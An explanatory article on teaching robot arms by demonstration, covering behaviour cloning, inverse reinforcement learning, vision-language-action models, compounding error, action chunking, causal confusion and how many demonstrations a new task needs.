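# Teaching robots by demonstration and carrying user preferences over to new settings

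## How a robot learns a task from a person

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or programming by demonstration, is a family of methods for teaching robots by example. A person performs a task or guides a robot through it, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into behaviour the robot can produce alone. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues recommend the approach in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2020) for behaviour that can be shown but is hard to script and hard to express as an optimisation problem. The teacher must know the task but needs little or no programming knowledge.

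Suppose a person wants a robot arm to carry a full cup of coffee across a table that has an open laptop on it. She takes hold of the arm and leads it through the motion, keeping the cup level, curving around the laptop and setting the cup down on the far side. After a few repetitions, she expects the arm to do the task alone, even if the laptop is somewhere else the next day. This scenario adapts an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), in which an arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table and a person sitting nearby pushes the arm whenever it moves in a way they dislike.

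### What a demonstration records

In kinesthetic teaching, a person leads the robot's arm by hand while the robot's own sensors record its joint angles and torques. The recorded motion is therefore one the robot can perform, and nobody has to translate a human movement into a robot movement. However, Ravichandar and colleagues note that the smoothness of the data depends on how smoothly the teacher moves the arm, and that the data often need cleaning up afterwards. They also note that the method suits arms much better than legged robots or robotic hands.

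In teleoperation, the person steers the robot with a joystick, virtual-reality controllers, or a "leader" arm whose joint movements the robot reproduces. The system records the robot's state, the camera images, and the operator's commands at each moment. These records closely match what the robot can do. But every hour of data takes up a robot and an operator, and operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that only a fraction of the teleoperation data collected seems to end up useful for training.

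A cheaper option is to record demonstrations without a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a hand-held gripper from about $73 of parts and mounted a single action camera on it, which cost $298 with its accessories. A person does the task with the gripper, and software uses the video and the camera's motion sensor to recover the gripper's path through space and how far its fingers are open. The robot later carries the same camera in the same place on its gripper, so the images it receives look almost identical to those in the demonstrations. The recordings contain no joint angles for the robot's arm, and some motions that are easy for a person are impossible for a given robot, so Chi and colleagues filter out demonstrations that the target arm could not follow.

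Ordinary video of people is the most plentiful source and the furthest from robot control. It shows hands handling real objects but contains no motor commands. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tension between scale and closeness to the robot, in which data that is easier to gather takes more work to turn into actions. Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained a model on more than one million hours of first-person human video, while the large robot collections in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) run to 10,000 or 20,000 hours.

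The best teaching method depends on the task. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) found that data from hand-guiding, or kinesthetic teaching, produced the best-performing policies except where contact forces were present. Most participants found hand-guiding more intuitive, but most would choose teleoperation for large-scale data collection. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared hand-guiding, a joystick, and hand gestures on the same physical tasks. The joystick did very well on simple grasps from above, and gestures did better than expected.

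For the coffee cup, any of these methods would capture the curve around the laptop. None of them would capture the reason for it.

### Copying the actions

One attempt at the task yields a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish:

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, usually camera images and joint positions, and $a_t$ is the action at that step. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the learned rule that turns an observation into the next action. In current systems it is a neural network, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

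Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each observed situation. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, gives a simple version, which in the symbols used here is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(o,a)\in D} \lVert a - \pi_\theta(o) \rVert^2$$

$D$ is the set of all observation–action pairs in the demonstrations. $L$ is the sum, over these pairs, of the squared distance between the demonstrated action $a$ and the predicted action $\pi_\theta(o)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce $L$.

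The squared error has a defect that matters on a table with a laptop in the middle. Suppose that half the demonstrations pass 20 centimetres to the left of the laptop and half pass 20 centimetres to the right. From the same starting image, the prediction with the smallest total error is the average of the two, which goes straight over the keyboard. Modern policies therefore learn a probability distribution over actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the objective as

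$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell)\sim D} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

The new symbol $\ell$ is a written instruction, such as "bring the coffee to the far side", and $a_{t:t+H}$ is an action chunk, a short run of future actions that the policy predicts at once. The term $\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrator's actual chunk, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the demonstrations. Training raises that probability. With two demonstrated routes, the best solution puts half the probability on each and almost none on the keyboard. If the policy is limited to a single best guess with a fixed bell-shaped spread around it, this objective reduces to the squared error above and has the same defect. Many recent systems represent the distribution by flow matching, in which the network starts from random numbers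 and refines them over several steps into an action chunk.

Both formulas score the policy only on its agreement with recorded actions. They account for spilled coffee only to the extent that the demonstrators avoided spilling it. They also don't cover what happens once small errors have moved the arm into situations that no demonstration contains.

### Inferring what the person wants

A different approach treats the demonstration as evidence about the person's aims. Losey and colleagues model the person as having a reward function in mind, a formula that scores behaviour by how well it matches what they want. Its core is a weighted sum of features:

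$$r = w \cdot \phi = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_N\phi_N$$

A feature $\phi_i$ is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ expresses how much this person cares about it. (Their full formula also subtracts a penalty for the effort the person spends on pushing the robot.)

In an invented example, the features are how level the cup stays, how far it keeps from the laptop and how direct the route is. A straight path over the laptop scores 1, 0 and 1 on these, and a curved path scores 1, 1 and 0.5. For someone whose weights are 3, 2 and 1, the weighted total is 4 for the straight path and 5.5 for the curve, so the robot should take the curve. For someone who worries less about the laptop, with a second weight of 0.2, the same two paths total 4 and 3.7, so the robot should take the straight path.

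Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards, from demonstrated behaviour to the weights that would explain it. The robot can then search for the trajectory with the highest reward in any situation it meets. If the laptop moves, a cloned policy will bend its path around the new position only if it learned in training to connect the curve with the laptop. A handful of demonstrations with the laptop in one place may not be enough for that. By contrast, a reward function that includes distance from the laptop accounts for the new position automatically. Losey and colleagues describe a similar case in which a person pushes the arm closer to one table and the robot then also moves closer to a second table that the person never touched.

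The robot can learn the person's preference only if its list of features includes the one the person cares about. Even then, a few demonstrations usually fit more than one set of weights on those features, so the robot may infer the wrong reason for a path it has observed correctly.

### Vision-language-action models

Most prominent robot systems of 2026 rely on copying at very large scale. Figure, Unitree, Nvidia and the startup Physical Intelligence all use vision-language-action models, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. These models are large pretrained neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

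Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web data to connect pictures with text, and train it further to produce actions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes how this worked in RT-2, Google's 2023 model that gave this class of models its name. The model received a camera image and a request to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose framed photograph stood on the counter. It returned a string of numbers encoding a target position, rotation and opening for the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated. No robot demonstration had involved Swift. The model had learned to recognize her face from web data and to move a can from more than 130,000 teleoperated episodes that Google's workers had recorded on 13 robots over 17 months.

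Training on robot data usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers mix demonstrations from many robots and tasks to produce a broad base model. For *π0* (2024), an early model from Physical Intelligence, the mixture covered 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, plus a public collection from 22 robots, and the base model could do many things at a rudimentary level. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, developers train the same network further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of demonstrations for a particular robot or job. Data from the setting where the robot will work can be a small share of the total. The successor model π0.5 works in people's homes, but Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in homes, and 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, such as other robots and the web.

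Outside developers can now do the second stage themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets developers upload their own recordings, start fine-tuning on the company's computers and then run the adapted model over a network connection. If the coffee-carrying arm used such a model, its owner would be adding a few demonstrations to a model already trained on thousands of hours of other people's. Those earlier demonstrations would probably still influence much of how the arm behaves near laptops, at least at first.

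Written instructions for robot models have mostly named the task without specifying how to do it. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) extends the prompt to cover both. Each training episode for its five-billion-parameter model can be labelled with its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The prompt can also include pictures of what the scene should look like a moment later. The labels let the model learn from clumsy or failed attempts without blending them into its best behaviour, and an operator can then request a fast, high-quality performance. However, the quality labels reflect a general standard set by the people who annotated the data, not the preferences of an individual user.

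### The task goal and the user preference

The task goal is the outcome that completes the task, which in this example is the cup standing on the far side of the table. The user preference is how a particular person wants the robot to reach that goal. The coffee drinker wants the cup kept upright throughout and well away from the laptop. An arm that swings the cup over the keyboard and sets it down safely has reached the task goal but ignored the preference about the laptop.

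Experiments on robot learning also separate a task's goal from requirements on the motion. Each simulated task in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines a goal position with one such requirement: staying close to the table, not passing above a laptop, or keeping a cup upright.

The boundary between task and preference depends on how the goal is defined. Losey and colleagues count tilting the cup enough to spill the coffee as doing the task incorrectly, and carrying it too high above the table as going against a personal preference. A spill is a failure for every user if the goal is to deliver a full cup. But if the goal is only to deliver the cup, keeping it level becomes a matter of preference, and a robot could meet the goal by delivering an empty cup.

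### From playback to pretrained models

The term "programming by demonstration" appeared in software research in the mid-1980s, and roboticists adopted it for methods in which a worker moved a robot arm through a series of positions and the arm played them back. Playback worked on assembly lines where every part was identical but failed when parts varied. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. For years afterward, researchers typically trained a separate policy for each robot and task. Kadam and Parsa trace the change since then through four models: RT-1 (December 2022), a small network trained on about 130,000 episodes; RT-2 (July 2023); π0.5 (April 2025), which cleaned homes that were not in its training data; and π0.7 (April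 2026), which folded laundry on a robot with no laundry training. Losey still calls learning from humans an unsolved question after more than 30 years of research.

The person with the coffee still needs to know how much teaching the robot requires before it can do the task. She also needs to know which parts of the skill, and of her preferences about how to use it, carry over when the cup, the laptop or the whole kitchen changes, and whether she can rely on the result when she is no longer watching the arm.

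## Compounding error: why copied behaviour drifts off course

A robot arm can predict the demonstrator's actions very accurately and still carry the cup over the laptop. Suppose it moves the cup a few millimetres too far to the left at one step. The next camera image shows the cup slightly off every path in the demonstrations. The policy has less training data for that position, so its next action is likely to be a little worse, taking the cup further from the demonstrated paths. This growth of small mistakes is called compounding error.

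Ordinary prediction error is the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in situations the demonstrator reached. Developers can measure it on held-out recordings, without moving a robot. Compounding error appears only when the policy acts, because each action affects what the policy observes next. The policy's own actions can therefore lead it into situations that differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, since a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next.

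### How fast mistakes can add up

For plain behaviour cloning, the damage can grow with the square of the task's length, as Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the demonstrator visits, the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with average probability $\varepsilon$. Then

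$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. Roughly, the policy has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Some problems really are this bad, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

Costs grow more slowly if a mistake is easy to undo. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $u$ for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Their bound is

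$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon T$$

If the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only as $\varepsilon T$, but if the cup has already tipped over, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and a low error rate on the demonstrator's recordings does not guarantee a low one in those situations.

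Take a task of 50 steps and a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. Suppose that a single mistake makes every later step wrong as well. Step $t$ then goes right only if none of the first $t$ steps contained a mistake, which has probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) = 50 - \frac{0.99\,(1-0.99^{50})}{0.01} \approx 50 - 39.1 = 10.9$$

If the robot instead corrects each mistake immediately, the expected number of wrong steps is $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. Over 100 steps, the expected number is 37.2 without recovery and 1 with it. Attempts without recovery also vary widely. About 60% of the 50-step attempts contain no mistake, and the other 40% average about 28 wrong steps.

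### Showing the robot how to recover

Pomerleau met this problem with his driving network, ALVINN. He trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road images and warned in *ALVINN* that a network learning from real driving would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, which a competent driver rarely provides.

When he later trained the network on a human driver, Pomerleau made the missing examples in software. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes shifting each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off centre. The program adjusted the steering direction for each copy to allow for the shift. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van along parts of the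 same road that were not in its training data, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

The trick relies on simple geometry. A program can work out how a road would look from half a metre to the left and which way to steer from there. It is much harder to work out how a cup would look after slipping in a gripper, or how the arm should respond.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets its recovery examples by letting the policy make its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues set out the procedure:

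1. The expert demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The robot runs this policy and records the situations it reaches, including ones that no demonstration contains.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and retrain the policy on the whole collection.
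5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take control for some steps. Otherwise a weak policy may mostly end up in situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. Adding more ordinary demonstration laps did not improve the cloned policy, because the expert's laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had always jumped from some distance away and so never showed what to do right next to one. With DAgger, the policy reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them.

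This takes a lot of work from the teacher. Each round in the racing game produced about 1,000 images to label with a steering direction, or roughly 15,000 over 15 rounds. For Mario, each of the 20 rounds produced 5,000 examples, and the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the expert must decide, for every situation, whether they agree with the learner's action and, if they don't, what it should have done. That is manageable with a steering wheel but much less natural with a robot arm, where a person would have to specify a movement without feeling its effect. The robot also has to run a flawed policy to collect the data, so it could spill a full cup onto an open laptop.

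People could instead step in only when something is about to go wrong. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık argues that such interventions can teach the robot a good deal, but that existing methods often reduce each one to a fixed penalty. This discards information about how the person corrected the robot, such as the direction in which they pushed its arm to keep it away from the laptop.

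Another low-effort option is noise injection, in which the system adds small random errors to some of the expert's actions as it carries them out. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, and the recordings show how. This needs no repeated rounds of running and labelling. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) found that enough noise roughly matched the results of more elaborate iterative methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger, which could suffer when poor early policies led the robot into unhelpful situations.

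### Predicting several actions at once

The remedies so far change the data, but developers can also change what the policy predicts. Many recent policies predict a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy uses a new observation.

Predicting actions in chunks means the policy makes fewer decisions, but this can't be the whole explanation for why chunking helps. With chunks of ten actions, the 50-step task needs five decisions. If each decision still had only a 1% chance of going wrong, and one wrong chunk spoiled everything after it, the expected number of wrong steps would fall from 10.9 to about 1.5. But ten actions are harder to predict than one. If each action carries its own 1% risk, the chance of a mistake somewhere in a chunk is 9.6%. Counting the whole chunk as wrong in that case brings the expected number of wrong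 steps back up to about 12.6.

Zhang and colleagues give a better explanation of why chunking helps, based on stability. A system is stable in their sense if the effects of a small disturbance fade with time. Many robot arms come close to this because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards the position the policy has commanded. A command that is two millimetres off puts the gripper about two millimetres off, and the error doesn't grow by itself. It can grow when the policy observes the error and reacts badly, then reacts badly to the result. While executing a chunk of actions, the policy doesn't react to new observations, so earlier disturbances have time to fade. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems.

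Longer chunks reduce the risk from the policy's own errors, but they are riskier when the surroundings change because the robot reacts more slowly. If someone moves the laptop halfway through a chunk, the arm carries on with the old plan until the policy receives its next observation.

Policies also need to handle situations where several actions are valid. When ALVINN reached a fork in the road, it could output two very different directions, and Pomerleau reports that the steering command often swung back and forth between them. A coffee-carrying arm could similarly head left of the laptop at one step and right at the next. Flow and diffusion policies, which both refine random numbers into actions, can pick one route without averaging the two. Chunking then holds the arm to that route for several steps. Current vision-language-action models such as π0.5 combine such a policy with chunking.

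### Does a longer task need more demonstrations?

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound suggests that behaviour cloning should do badly on long tasks. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the length of the task can matter much less. Their result assumes that training maximises the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, as in the objective for π0.5 above, and that some setting of the policy reproduces the demonstrator exactly. It also assumes that the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and a fixed number $R$. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

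$$\text{expected reward lost} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among. The length $T$ does not appear explicitly, but $|\Pi|$ and $R$ can depend on it. $|\Pi|$ does if each step has its own policy, but nearly all practical systems use the same network throughout. $R$ depends on how the task is scored. If the robot earns one point for delivering the cup, $R$ is 1 however long the route is. But if it can earn a point at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much better than growing with $T^2$.

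The improvement comes from analysing whole attempts. The log-probabilities of the individual actions add up to a score for the whole sequence, so training on them also limits the chance that an attempt departs from the demonstrator's behaviour at any point. In the 50-step example, that chance is about 40%. A departure can lose at most $R$, no matter how many later steps it spoils. The example fixed the error at 1% per step, which makes longer tasks fail more often, but under the conditions of Foster and colleagues, a longer task does not need more demonstrations to reach the same chance of an attempt with no departures.

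The guarantee is weaker if the demonstrator's behaviour varies, for example by passing the laptop on the left one day and on the right the next. The loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $T^2$ in tasks with a reward at every step.

Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on these guarantees for every class of policies. This limits the classical case for DAgger, but DAgger can still help on some tasks. In one they construct, the expert's first move is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct one step later. DAgger learns this task quickly, while learning from recordings alone takes many demonstrations. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, making the task longer did not significantly worsen the cloned policy. It did worsen the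 policy in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complicated expert.

Ross and Bagnell's bound and the analysis by Foster and colleagues both rely on the policy often choosing exactly the demonstrator's action. This is reasonable for a button press or the next word in a sentence, but not for a continuous quantity such as a robot's gripper position, where a policy that predicts 10.01 centimetres instead of 10 has not matched exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the right actions while its rate of exact matches stays at zero. In that case $\varepsilon$ equals 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

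They then prove that the problem can be severe even in apparently easy conditions, where the demonstrator is consistent and changes its actions smoothly as the situation changes, and disturbances fade quickly with or without the demonstrator's control. The learner has only the demonstrations and does not know exactly how the system responds to its actions. For some problems of this kind, any smooth learned policy whose randomness does not depend on the situation can make larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor proportional to $1.05^T$ over $T$ steps, up to a ceiling. $1.05^T$ is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. The result holds for any algorithm that produces such a policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice on the robot.

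A simplified version shows how this happens. Let $x$ be the arm's distance off course. In one world, each step multiplies $x$by 1.2. In another, each step multiplies it by $-1.2$, so the arm also switches sides of the path. The demonstrations never leave the path, so they look the same in both worlds. A policy that adds a correction of $-1.2x$ removes the error in the first world. In the second, it turns $x$ into $-2.4x$, and an error of 1 millimetre grows to about 80 millimetres after five steps. Every smooth, fixed correction fails in at least one of the two worlds. In the actual theorem, the errors would fade if the robot did nothing, but then it would fail to copy the demonstrator.

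Randomness can help here. A policy that picks between $-1.2x$ and $+1.2x$ by a coin toss has a 50% chance of erasing the error at every step, in either world. Diffusion policies can represent this kind of randomness, which may be why they help even when there is only one correct way to do the task. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated problem built for their proof. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. With ordinary cloning, prediction error on held-out recordings fell during training while errors in use rose, so a developer who checked only the prediction error would have thought the policy was improving.

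In an unstable system, where disturbances grow unless something corrects them, the worst-case error grows exponentially for every method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations. Avoiding this requires different data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path, and Zhang and colleagues show that injected noise can provide enough spread. ALVINN's shifted images served the same purpose.

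These results are compatible. Foster and colleagues give a guarantee for policies that can match the demonstrator exactly, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that no such guarantee exists for some continuous-action problems. Error need not grow exponentially whenever actions are continuous, since the walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions and did not get worse over longer tasks. An arm with a good position controller is probably closer to the stable case while it carries the cup, and chunking should help. Once the cup has started to tip, the task is closer to the unstable case.

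None of these theorems gives an error rate for a particular vision-language-action model. The simulated tests support the explanations for why action chunks and varied data help, but they don't measure how much drift remains when a large pretrained model works in a home kitchen. Practice after imitation can reduce drift further by exposing the policy to its own mistakes.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong cue

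A policy can also fail without drifting. In an invented example, the person holds the arm still for the first five steps while someone fills the cup, then moves it steadily for 45 steps. The policy's input includes the arm's previous action. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the arm starts to move, so its error on the recording is about 2%. But when the robot follows this rule by itself, it starts at rest and never moves.

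In this fault, called causal confusion, the policy relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues identified the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) and called it causal misidentification. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom as low error on the recorded data and poor performance once the policy is in control.

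Compounding error begins with small inaccuracies, but a causally confused policy can be wrong from the first step it takes on its own, even if it is almost perfectly accurate on the demonstrations. Such a policy relies on a cue that predicts the demonstrator's action without causing it. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because the misleading cue will predict the action in those too. Extra inputs can even make the policy worse by adding more misleading cues.

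An especially common failure is for a policy to copy the previous action. According to *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), a standard imitation policy tends to do this when it receives that action as an input, because successive actions in expert demonstrations are so similar. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and finds it widespread in policies that use a history of observations.

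Pomerleau had guarded against something similar in the first ALVINN. One of the network's inputs indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. The answer rarely changed, so the network could have done well by copying the input. Pomerleau gave that input random values early in training, which forced the network to use the current image instead.

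De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes. The system first learns policies for many hypotheses about which inputs cause the expert's actions, then runs targeted tests to find the right hypothesis. De Haan and colleagues saw evidence of the problem in natural imitation tasks but validated their remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones. The remedy also requires the learner to act in the environment during training. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents* avoids this requirement by targeting the previous action directly.

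Later work looks for easier ways to find out what matters. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the system's starting state to find out which inputs the policy should ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they apply it to two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses the demonstrator's gaze during training to steer the policy towards relevant parts of the image. In the coffee task, a glance at the laptop as the cup goes past would suggest that the laptop affects the route, but it would not show how far away the person wants the cup to stay.

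## Sample efficiency: how much teaching a new task needs

Several remedies for compounding error require more work from the teacher, but the owner of the coffee-carrying arm would rather show it the task once. How close a robot can come to learning from a single demonstration depends on its sample efficiency, which is how much human teaching it needs to reach a given level of performance.

Let $S(n)$ be the task success rate over a fixed set of test situations after $n$ demonstrations of a new task. The number of demonstrations needed for a target success rate $s$ is then

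$$n^*(s) = \min\{\,n : S(n) \ge s\,\}$$

A method with a smaller $n^*(s)$ is more sample efficient at that target. One method can need fewer demonstrations than another to reach 60% but more to reach 90%. The number also depends on the test situations, since an arm needs less teaching if the mug is always in the same spot than if it could be anywhere on the table.

### Demonstrations, user time and prior data

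Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* that three well-known multi-task systems need roughly 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. Some newer systems need only one. That count covers only demonstrations of the new task, not the user's time or the data that developers had already collected.

The user's time includes more than the demonstrations themselves:

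$$t_{\text{user}} = t_{\text{setup}} + n\,(t_{\text{demo}} + t_{\text{reset}}) + t_{\text{practice}}$$

Here $t_{\text{reset}}$ is the time spent putting the objects back after each demonstration, and $t_{\text{practice}}$ is any time the person spends supervising the robot's practice. Time spent answering the robot's questions would also add to the total. *Introducing S1*, published by the robotics company Skild AI in August 2026, gives a timeline for teaching a robot to pot a plant. The soil, pot and plant arrived at 8:54 in the evening, recording began at 9:16, the single demonstration was finished by 9:22, and the robot started work at 9:27. Teaching took 11 minutes from the start of recording, or 33 minutes counting the time spent moving furniture and setting up the scene.

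A demonstration count may also leave out the robot's practice time. In *ReGIL*, Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) reached a success rate above 75% on three real tasks with one demonstration of each and less than an hour of practice by the robot. If someone has to reset the objects or watch for accidents during that practice, teaching takes much more of a person's time than the demonstration alone.

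Prior data can be far larger than either of the other two. In *Any2Act* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot performed six new tasks after one demonstration of each, with an average success rate of 57.5%. The researchers had already trained its network on 1.2 million recordings of people steering the same type of robot through about 10,000 other tasks. The recordings total 10,000 hours, almost five years of work for one operator at 40 hours a week.

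Whether those hours should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. The robot's owner did not spend them, and many owners can share the result. Spread over 1,000 new tasks, 10,000 hours comes to 10 hours per task, but over a million it comes to 36 seconds. However, a researcher who wants to know which algorithm learns more from the same evidence has to include all of it, as does a developer who is starting with a new type of robot and has no such collection.

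Prior data does not have to come from robots. Generalist AI, another robotics company, pretrained its model GEN-1 without any robot data, and each result it presented then took about one hour of robot data.

In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that learns a task from one video of a person, in 29 seconds on average, and then succeeds in 62% of attempts. They also fine-tuned several other models on up to 50 robot demonstrations per task. The best of these reached 56%, after 4.0 to 4.9 hours of data collection and computing per task, though nobody has to be present for the computing. HOST had already been trained on 193,462 robot recordings and 5,847 human videos. The fine-tuned models had learned from the same robot recordings, so a larger robot collection does not explain HOST's lead. Fine-tuning also damaged older skills, and the best fine-tuned model's success on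 tasks it had already mastered fell to 43%. HOST kept its original performance because its weights never changed.

### Teaching a thousand tasks with one demonstration each

Dreczkowski and colleagues reduce the need for demonstrations by building knowledge about manipulation into the system. They divide each task into two phases. During alignment, the gripper moves to a suitable position relative to the object, and any path to that position will do. During interaction, it carries out the manipulation itself, such as pushing a plug into a socket, and the exact motion matters. Their method, Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer or MT3, stores a recording of the interaction and the position from which it began. To perform a task, it works through four steps:

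1. It reads the name of the skill from the user's written request and finds all the stored demonstrations of that skill.
2. It compares the object in front of the robot with the objects in those demonstrations and retrieves the one that is most similar in shape and position.
3. It estimates how the object has moved and turned since the demonstration, and a motion planner takes the gripper to the matching starting position.
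4. It replays the demonstrated gripper motion from there.

The geometry in step 3 is short:

$$T^{\text{test}}_{\text{gripper}} = T_\delta \, T^{\text{demo}}_{\text{gripper}}$$

Each $T$ is a matrix that describes both a position and an orientation, and $T_\delta$ is the object's movement between the demonstration and the present scene. Suppose that in the demonstration, seen from above, the mug stood at (0, 0) and the gripper started at (0, 10), in centimetres. The mug now stands at (30, 20) and has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. Turning the gripper's offset from the mug by the same angle changes it from (0, 10) to (−10, 0), so the gripper should start at (20, 20), also turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The robot doesn't need to learn this from examples of moved mugs.

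Dreczkowski and colleagues ran a controlled comparison across four kinds of manipulation, with 12 tasks that appeared in the demonstrations and eight that involved new objects. They varied the number of demonstrations per task from one to 50. They compared MT3 with ordinary behaviour cloning, which used a single policy for the whole motion, and with three hybrids that split the motion into the same two phases as MT3 but used behaviour cloning for one or both. MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every other method with 50. Splitting the motion helped even when behaviour cloning handled both phases. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the split made learning about ten times as data-efficient.

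Dreczkowski and colleagues tested up to 50 demonstrations, and within that range behaviour cloning, which trains a single policy, did not catch up with the methods that split the task. The split methods improved quickly up to ten demonstrations and had levelled off by about 50, while behaviour cloning improved fastest between ten and 50. The researchers therefore expect behaviour cloning to overtake the split methods eventually. The crossover point would depend on how many tasks the policy learns and how similar they are, but they did not measure it. Each result comes from 36 attempts at the demonstrated tasks and 24 at the new ones, so a success rate of 50% on the demonstrated tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%.

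The comparison was fairly favourable to behaviour cloning in one respect, because the researchers generated 1,000 artificial approach paths from each demonstration to help the policy learn alignment. But MT3 also benefited from a position estimator and a shape encoder already trained on other data. The behaviour-cloning policy had no pretraining on other robot tasks, so the result does not show how MT3 would compare with a vision-language-action model.

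Behaviour cloning gained more from variety. When the researchers spread 150 demonstrations over 50 tasks, the single policy performed about as well as it had with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. MT3 cannot combine demonstrations in this way because it always selects one, so if an object needs a motion halfway between two stored motions, MT3 replays one of them unchanged.

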